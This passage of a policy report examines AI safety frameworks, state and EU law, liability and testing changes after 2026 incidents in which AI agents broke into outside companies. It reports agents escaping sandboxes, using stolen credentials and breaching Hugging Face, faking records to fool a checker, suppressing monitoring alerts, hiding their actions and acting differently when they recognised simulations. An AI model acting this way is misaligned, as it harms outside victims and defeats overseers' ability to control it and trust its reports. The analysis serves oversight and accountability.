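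OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its verified access programme. This will help if another attack comes, but a victim that learns of the programme during a break-in may have no time to apply. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Broad access would also reach attackers, who can pose as defenders, as the operators of the espionage campaign did. Faster emergency checks for organisations under attack could help some victims without opening the model to everyone.

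### Released weights

The Z.ai model could help Hugging Face because anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. This also makes most of the safeguards described above ineffective. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to copies run elsewhere. Refusal training is built into the weights, but users can weaken or remove it with further training. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it cannot recall the copies.

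Restrictions on closed models therefore mostly delay wider access to similar hacking abilities. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, the gap AISI estimated in July, one could match Astra between January and April 2027. Defenders would still have several months to use the restricted model to find and fix flaws, although many organisations are slow to install fixes.

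OpenAI's framework also says it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that refusing a request achieves little if the user can get the same answer elsewhere. But attackers may prefer a model that is easier to use or cheaper to run, so a second unprotected model can still add to the danger.

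### Criticisms and the companies' replies

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

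| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy each other's practices without solving any technical problem. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

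These ratings are based on what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. They also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, and scoring involves judgement. The criteria come from an earlier proposal led by one of the study's authors, so a company could lose points for a sensible system that differs from that proposal. According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field.

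One of its main criticisms is that companies' policies are vaguely worded. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development. OpenAI's High threshold is also vague, since experts could easily disagree about whether a target is "reasonably hardened". OpenAI's rule on internal safeguards is open to different readings too. The framework requires protection against misalignment at High, but it links the danger to a model's ability to work alone for long periods and sets no threshold for that ability.

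Anthropic argues in its policy that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will be decisive or which safeguards will be enough. This is a fair point about individual benchmarks, which become outdated within months, but it is a less convincing reason for a company not to state how much harm it would accept, because that limit does not depend on the latest test.

The companies also publish little of their reasoning about how much harm a capability could cause. For Astra, OpenAI named three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major break-in at international financial institutions. It kept the full safeguards report private, partly because the details could help attackers. This justifies withholding attack methods, but a rough estimate of the remaining risk would be of little use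 to attackers.

Companies also largely judge themselves. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer's role in detail. OpenAI did use outside testers for Astra, but its own leadership decided what the results meant. Self-assessment makes disputes hard to settle. In February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI rejected the claim.

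Companies can also weaken their commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do by itself from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits unconditionally to the stricter measures. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic does promise to follow the stricter measures when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same, and it now aims to have outside experts review its risk reports.

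The argument is coherent, but any developer could use it to justify continuing, since each can point to the others. The change's effect on public safety depends on whether Anthropic's restraint would have influenced its competitors, and there is little evidence either way.

The most serious gap for outsiders may be that the thresholds mainly concern what a model can do and how criminals might misuse it. Most of the models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, that fall well short of OpenAI's High threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed no hacking skill to send the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers a model's own behaviour, but only sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

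OpenAI goes further. Its threat model for Astra explicitly includes attacks on outsiders that no user requested, and its August announcements extended monitoring to training and testing. It also plans to broaden its framework to cover the environments models operate in. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only area in the 2025 version whose thresholds require safeguards against misalignment. A model below High does not trigger those safeguards.

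A framework could also set a limit on behaviour. For example, a developer might withhold open web access from any agent that attacks outsiders in more than 1 in 1,000 simulated runs, however skilled it is. The developer would need about 3,000 independent runs without an attack to show with 95% confidence that an agent stays below that rate. A large company could afford this, but the result would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in real use if it recognised the simulations and behaved differently in them.

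## What laws and government testers require

A large AI developer can now violate California law by breaking its own published safety framework. The EU has broader rules with much larger fines, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In all three places, whether a model is covered depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
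|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No |
| Who it covers | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission names | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
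| Before release | Tests, a risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office | A public summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk | The same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

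None of these laws requires government approval before a model goes on sale. They also don't provide compensation for outsiders, who have to seek it under older law.

### The EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU, wherever they are based. They must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, whose safety and security chapter came out in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

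The code names four risks that every signatory must assess. One is cyber offence, which covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks easier, for instance by finding flaws or writing exploits for people who could not do so themselves. This definition mainly describes help for attackers. An agent that attacks a stranger without instructions fits better under another of the four, loss of control. (The other two are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation.)

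For each risk, a signatory works out how the harm could come about, tests the model and compares the result with limits it set in advance. It has promised not to release the model if the risk exceeds those limits. It must normally bring in independent evaluators too. The signatory chooses the limits, so it can pass by setting lenient ones, but the AI Office receives its reasoning and can challenge it.

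The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. The five-day rule would probably apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack on Hugging Face, since Sol was already a public product. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to the research model that did most of the damage, because the Act's duties depend on a model being on the market.

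The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. A company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to €600 million.

### California

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

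The last condition excludes a lot of cybercrime. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a similar campaign might not count as a cyberattack without meaningful oversight even if it caused a billion dollars in damage. California's definition therefore focuses on attacks that agents carry out alone, while the EU's description of cyber offence focuses on the help they give people.

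Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a particular test or set a level of ability at which a developer must hold a model back. But if a company's own framework requires a delay, it can be fined for releasing the model early. Because precise promises are easier to break, companies have a reason to keep theirs vague.

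Most of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, a stage the law covers less fully. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can hand a new model to a testing company without publishing anything. The developer must still send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

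Developers must report an attack only if it counts as a "critical safety incident". The harm must include death or injury, or result from a catastrophic risk. The only exception to this harm requirement is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, partly because the law excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running.

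That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests, because it applies only to the deception rule and only to tests designed to bring out deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure how well agents build exploits, but OpenAI's agents faked records while looking for ways to fool a checker. OpenAI might therefore have had to report their behaviour if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did.

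The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. By September, he had called its failure to cover the attack a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

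### New York and other states

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the last changes brought it closer to California's law. The two laws now define "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" the same way, so New York's shorter deadline alone would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable.

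New York's 72-hour reporting period can also start earlier. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, it begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for its investigation to finish. Large developers must register with a new state office, which may consider additional reporting requirements and could partly close the gap without a new law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the attorney general had set up an enforcement team.

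Illinois has enacted a similar law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would impose comparable duties but override many state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but argued that it would be harmful on balance because it would override so much state law.

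### Government testers

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of NIST. Neither is a regulator. Developers give them models before release under voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. Refusing does not break any British or American law on AI testing, though California would require a large developer to disclose to what extent it had used outside evaluators.

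Neither institute can stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's finding that it sometimes attacked simulated outsiders. But customers and other researchers learned about the problem from that finding, and they might not have otherwise.

Voluntary access lets companies share unreleased models and switch off filters for the testers without worrying that each result will lead to a fine. But an institute that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. AISI's reports on Astra and Claude Mythos 5 show little sign of this, as they were highly critical of both models. A company could still offer too little time for thorough testing, or a version that differs from the one it later sells.

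The institutes don't need permission to test a downloadable model, so they could examine Kimi K3 without its developer's help. But they can start only after release unless the developer cooperates.

### Computer crime and intent

A person who broke into Hugging Face the way OpenAI's agents did would probably have committed a crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a deliberate intrusion like this by a foreign state would likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law.

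Under that law, a person is generally guilty only if they knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission. The UK's Computer Misuse Act similarly requires the person to have known that the access was unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't be guilty of either offence. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack test programs on the company's own machines, and no evidence has emerged that anyone there wanted them to enter Hugging Face.

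Both laws include offences for reckless damage, but the offender must still have knowingly done something unauthorised. If a company keeps running an agent after learning that it attacks outsiders, a prosecutor might argue that the company has accepted the attacks as its own. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, it knew that its agents had reached the internet. But knowing that an agent may get online is quite different from knowing that it will break into another company.

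Intent is much easier to establish when a person directs an agent to commit a crime. The attacker who used Claude and Codex against 14 companies would still be legally responsible even if the agents did the technical work.

The US hacking law also lets some victims sue for their losses, but they must prove the unauthorised access that the law prohibits. The law expressly bars such suits for negligent software design, so a victim who claims that a developer built or trained an agent carelessly has to sue under a different law.

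### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the outsider has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused them a kind of harm that the law compensates. No intent is necessary. A well-known test from an American case of 1947 treats a failure to take a precaution as negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For example, suppose it would cost $50,000 to check a test network properly, and skipping the check creates a 1% chance of a $10 million break-in. The expected loss is $100,000, so the company should do the check. L includes losses to strangers, which a developer might leave out when it decides for itself how much safety is worth paying for.

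The accidental incidents look like fairly strong cases under this test. Checking that a supposedly isolated machine has no internet connection takes very little effort, and a hacking agent with a connection could plainly do damage. OpenAI did try to isolate its agents, but they had escaped in May and June, which makes it harder to argue that another escape in July was unforeseeable.

Proving carelessness may not be enough, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019, California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove their customers away but suffered no injury or property damage. A company whose main loss is the cost of investigating a break-in could face the same objection. The company might argue that deleted records or altered servers are damaged property, but courts disagree about whether data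 counts as property that can be damaged.

An outsider may also have to choose whom to sue. If a customer's agent causes the harm, the customer may have given it careless instructions, the harness maker may have left out a confirmation step, and the developer may have trained a model that ignores limits, so each can blame the others. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

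Under product liability law, a victim has to prove only that a product was defective and caused damage, not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used it. It covers lost or corrupted data only if the victim did not use the data professionally. It probably would not cover an unreleased model in a test either, because nobody had put the model on the market.

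Many of the smaller harms will never reach a court because no single victim has a reason to sue. A gym member who loses a place on a waiting list has almost nothing to claim, and the volunteer who dealt with AISI's fake contributors lost mainly time. Thousands of such losses could still add up to a serious harm. A public authority can act for all the victims at once, as California has tried to do.

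### California's suit against OpenAI

By late August 2026, Alabama had issued a subpoena in its investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states had also demanded transparency from the company about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

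California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of developing and testing models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

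The suit relies on two older areas of law. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. This claim depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was misleading, not on what the agents intended or whether Hugging Face lost a billion dollars. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 could be strong evidence, but it would be weaker if most of the undisclosed cases were minor and never affected anyone outside the company.

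The second is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares. California and several of its local governments used it against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. It is harder to apply here because the attack mainly harmed one private company. According to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could also endanger critical infrastructure and the public. A court would have to accept that this risk of future harm already interferes with the public's rights. OpenAI can reply that it has since tightened its controls, though the complaint also cites the company's own October report that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

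Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any resulting profits. The state is also seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend on what counts as a violation. Each entity would owe $200,000 for 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion for a million misleading messages to consumers. In a 2022 case over pelvic implants, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson that were based on a count of its deceptive communications. It isn't clear that any money from OpenAI would go to Hugging Face.

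OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, since Anthropic's and Google's models also broke into real companies, but it is a weaker legal defence. In a 1932 American negligence case, the owner of two tugboats argued that hardly any tugs carried radios to receive storm warnings. The court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

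## Protecting outsiders while agents are tested

Some of the precautions that protect outsiders from an agent under test also make the test less informative. Radios, by contrast, would not have made the tugboat owner's boats any worse at towing.

A skilled attacker would have access to the whole internet, look for ways around an agent's filters and ignore any rules. The most realistic test of hacking ability therefore gives the agent internet access and removes its filters, which also makes it the most dangerous test for outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that hacking tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

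The protections that testers remove can greatly reduce the risk to outsiders. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often agents attack surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions from the company's products. But a criminal with a downloadable model would not add those instructions, so testing with them gives little information about misuse.

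AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but admits it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all announced changes to their testing in August 2026. The main ones overlap a good deal.

| Change | Cause it addresses | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access without a specific reason | Agents could reach real companies | Evidence of what agents do with online tools, recent information and real people |
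| Limits stated in the instructions | Agents treated anything within reach as a fair target | Evidence of how agents behave when nobody sets limits |
| A check that each task has a solution | Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere | Problems that nobody has solved yet |
| Live monitoring that can end a run | Staff noticed days or months later | Some legitimate runs, because of false alarms |
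| Rules for outside testers | Anthropic and its partner misunderstood how the test machines were connected | Some variety, if small testers can't meet the rules |

Cutting off internet access protects outsiders the most but also makes tests the least realistic. OpenAI now bars its riskiest work from both direct and indirect internet access, so agents should no longer have a route like the package store. Some of this work can still use stored web pages. Anthropic wants hacking tests to have no outside connection except to the model itself, and testers to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks testers to have the model try to escape beforehand, ideally inside a second isolated environment, and to tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. A simulated internet could restore some realism, but GPT-6 Astra usually recognised that AISI's was simulated.

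Stating limits barely weakens a capability test, because the agent can still use its full skill on the permitted targets. Anthropic asks testers to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim becomes false and gives the agent reason to think that whatever it reaches must be simulated.

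The check for solvable tasks addresses a major cause of the Hugging Face attack. Before July, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

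However, a task that no model has solved may still have a solution, and testers would need such tasks to recognize a much stronger model. Removing them all would make the test saturate sooner. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which would let testers keep some of the hard ones. Even a solvable task does not always keep an agent in scope. AISI found that in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

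Live monitoring probably offers the best trade-off, because it hardly affects an agent that stays within its limits. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many agents before July, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, with the benefit of hindsight, and a different kind of attack could be harder to recognise.

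Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its own incidents. Monitoring is harder during training because a model that loses rewards whenever the monitor reacts may learn to evade it. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging such evasion.

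Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to its rules, and OpenAI promised to send its testing partners recommended controls. Anthropic has good reason to set conditions, because the break-ins involving its models all happened in a partner's environment. But such rules also give a developer some control over people who are supposed to check its work independently. A developer could refuse internet access for a test that might embarrass it, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason.

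### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Incident | Began | Tester noticed | How the victims learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | A maintainer had already refused the code; AISI told GitHub before publishing its account |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face breached on 11 July | 19 July, and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself and learned the source on 20 July |
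| Anthropic, three incidents | The earliest in April | 24 July | Anthropic contacted the companies on 27 July |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic had told them by September |

AISI was the quickest to notice, partly by luck. Its general security monitoring picked up the traffic through Tor, but it had no monitoring designed for the test itself. An agent that deceived the maintainer over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

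OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a security alert on 27 June led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the people on call decided the test didn't need to stop. When responders dealt with the package store's failure in early July, their leaders did not realize how significant the message board was.

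OpenAI did not suspect its own agents even after Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI then made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

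After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found the January incident while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case of similar or greater severity.

### What prompt notice would have changed

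On 10 July an OpenAI agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the message board. If OpenAI had been watching the board and warned Hugging Face that day, Hugging Face could have revoked the credentials before the first breach the next morning. A warning on 12 July would have been too late to prevent the breach, but OpenAI could still have shut down the agents at their source. Instead, Hugging Face had to remove the agents from its servers one cluster at a time.

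Notice would also have helped with the clean-up. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated without knowing who had attacked it or which model the attacker had used. The company hired outside specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Its staff used AI to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning, which would have shown much of what the agents took and where they put it.

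The companies in Anthropic's cases needed notice more, because the two it could reach in July had detected nothing. They had no reason to change stolen passwords or fix the weaknesses that had let Claude in. Suppose such a weakness gives criminals a 0.5% chance of breaking in each day. The chance of a break-in is then about 1.5% over three days and 36% over 90. A company may also be unable to restore deleted records if it has overwritten its backups by the time it hears about the attack.

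A developer can send a short first warning before it understands what happened. The warning needs to list the affected accounts and the times of access, and the explanation of the model's behaviour can come later. A developer may hesitate to contact anyone this early because a false alarm also causes trouble.

### Whether checks before release come too late

The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a check before release would not have covered it. Agents were already using strangers' accounts during training. On 13 May, one agent searched for a missing file using a Hugging Face token that somebody had accidentally made public. Agents also caused harm during ordinary internal work. For example, Claude Mythos 5 got around a state agency's fee while working on a researcher's statistics project.

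*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that the most significant near-term risks may come from inside AI companies, which often use their strongest models for months before releasing them. The article draws on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents across several developers. In some of these incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, agents escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

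The argument is right about timing, but checks before release are still useful because release gives criminals access and greatly increases the number of runs. But many of the 2026 break-ins happened during the tests that companies use to decide on safeguards before release. Simply running the same tests earlier exposes outsiders to the same danger earlier.

### Assessment before internal use

One proposal is to assess a model before a company's own staff and automated systems can use it widely. Because early tests can be dangerous, assessors could begin with no outside connection, then add stored pages and a few approved sites as the evidence improves. METR's May report shows that outside assessors can do some of this work, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models. No US federal framework requires companies to give such access.

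A model also changes during training, so one assessment can quickly go out of date. The rate of serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during a training run that contributed to OpenAI's research model. OpenAI now plans to set levels of misbehaviour at which it will intervene during a run. But an assessor can still miss a problem at every stage. Anthropic's checks gave no warning of its incidents, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

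Companies can also object to the delay, particularly for a model that only a few researchers will use. A sensible rule might therefore base the level of scrutiny on what the agent can access. An agent that can only edit files on an isolated machine needs less scrutiny than one with credentials and internet access.

### Independent investigation of incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that investigators look for causes in the system, such as its training data; in the context, such as hidden instructions; and in the agent's own reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company had causes in at least the context, which included the open connection and shared company name, and the agent's reasoning, since it assumed it had permission. To tell these causes apart, investigators need records of the agent's activity, documentation of the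 system and details of its tools. The paper recommends that developers keep this information and provide it on request.

METR wants independent researchers to have much deeper access when investigating the worst incidents. Under METR's proposal, The Decoder reports, they would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also judge whether the company's planned fixes addressed the cause. This could take weeks or months, compared with the six days the outside researchers had at OpenAI. A narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

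A company's investigation of its own incident can leave important gaps. OpenAI's technical report does not explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that in July Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

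Outside investigators may not be fully independent either, because they rely on companies' goodwill, as the government testers do. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, partly to investigate incidents, but it still needs companies' permission to see their models. Wider access also creates a security risk. Attackers stole one of METR's keys for public AI models earlier that year, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

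A public body with legal powers could get evidence without a company's permission. The US agency that investigates plane crashes can demand evidence, and the law keeps its official reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would make companies less afraid to be candid. Victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case with other evidence.

### Slower development

Anthropic distinguishes two ways of slowing AI development. A single company can put safety before speed when the two conflict, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in the summer. Or the whole field can agree on a pace, with some way to verify compliance. Anthropic supports the second, and some of its leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes the letter as a welcome landmark that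 brought AI companies and campaigners for a pause partly onto the same side.

An agreement among competitors to hold back would answer the objection that a careful company falls behind careless ones. But it would be hard to verify, because a training run looks much like any other large computing job from outside. It may also break competition law. Defenders would wait longer for better tools, while criminals could keep using existing models.

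Slower progress would not have closed the connections left open by mistake either. From April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. It also froze changes to its training tasks for roughly a month and found problems with more than 10% of them. Anthropic says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments, where Claude broke into a real company that same month.
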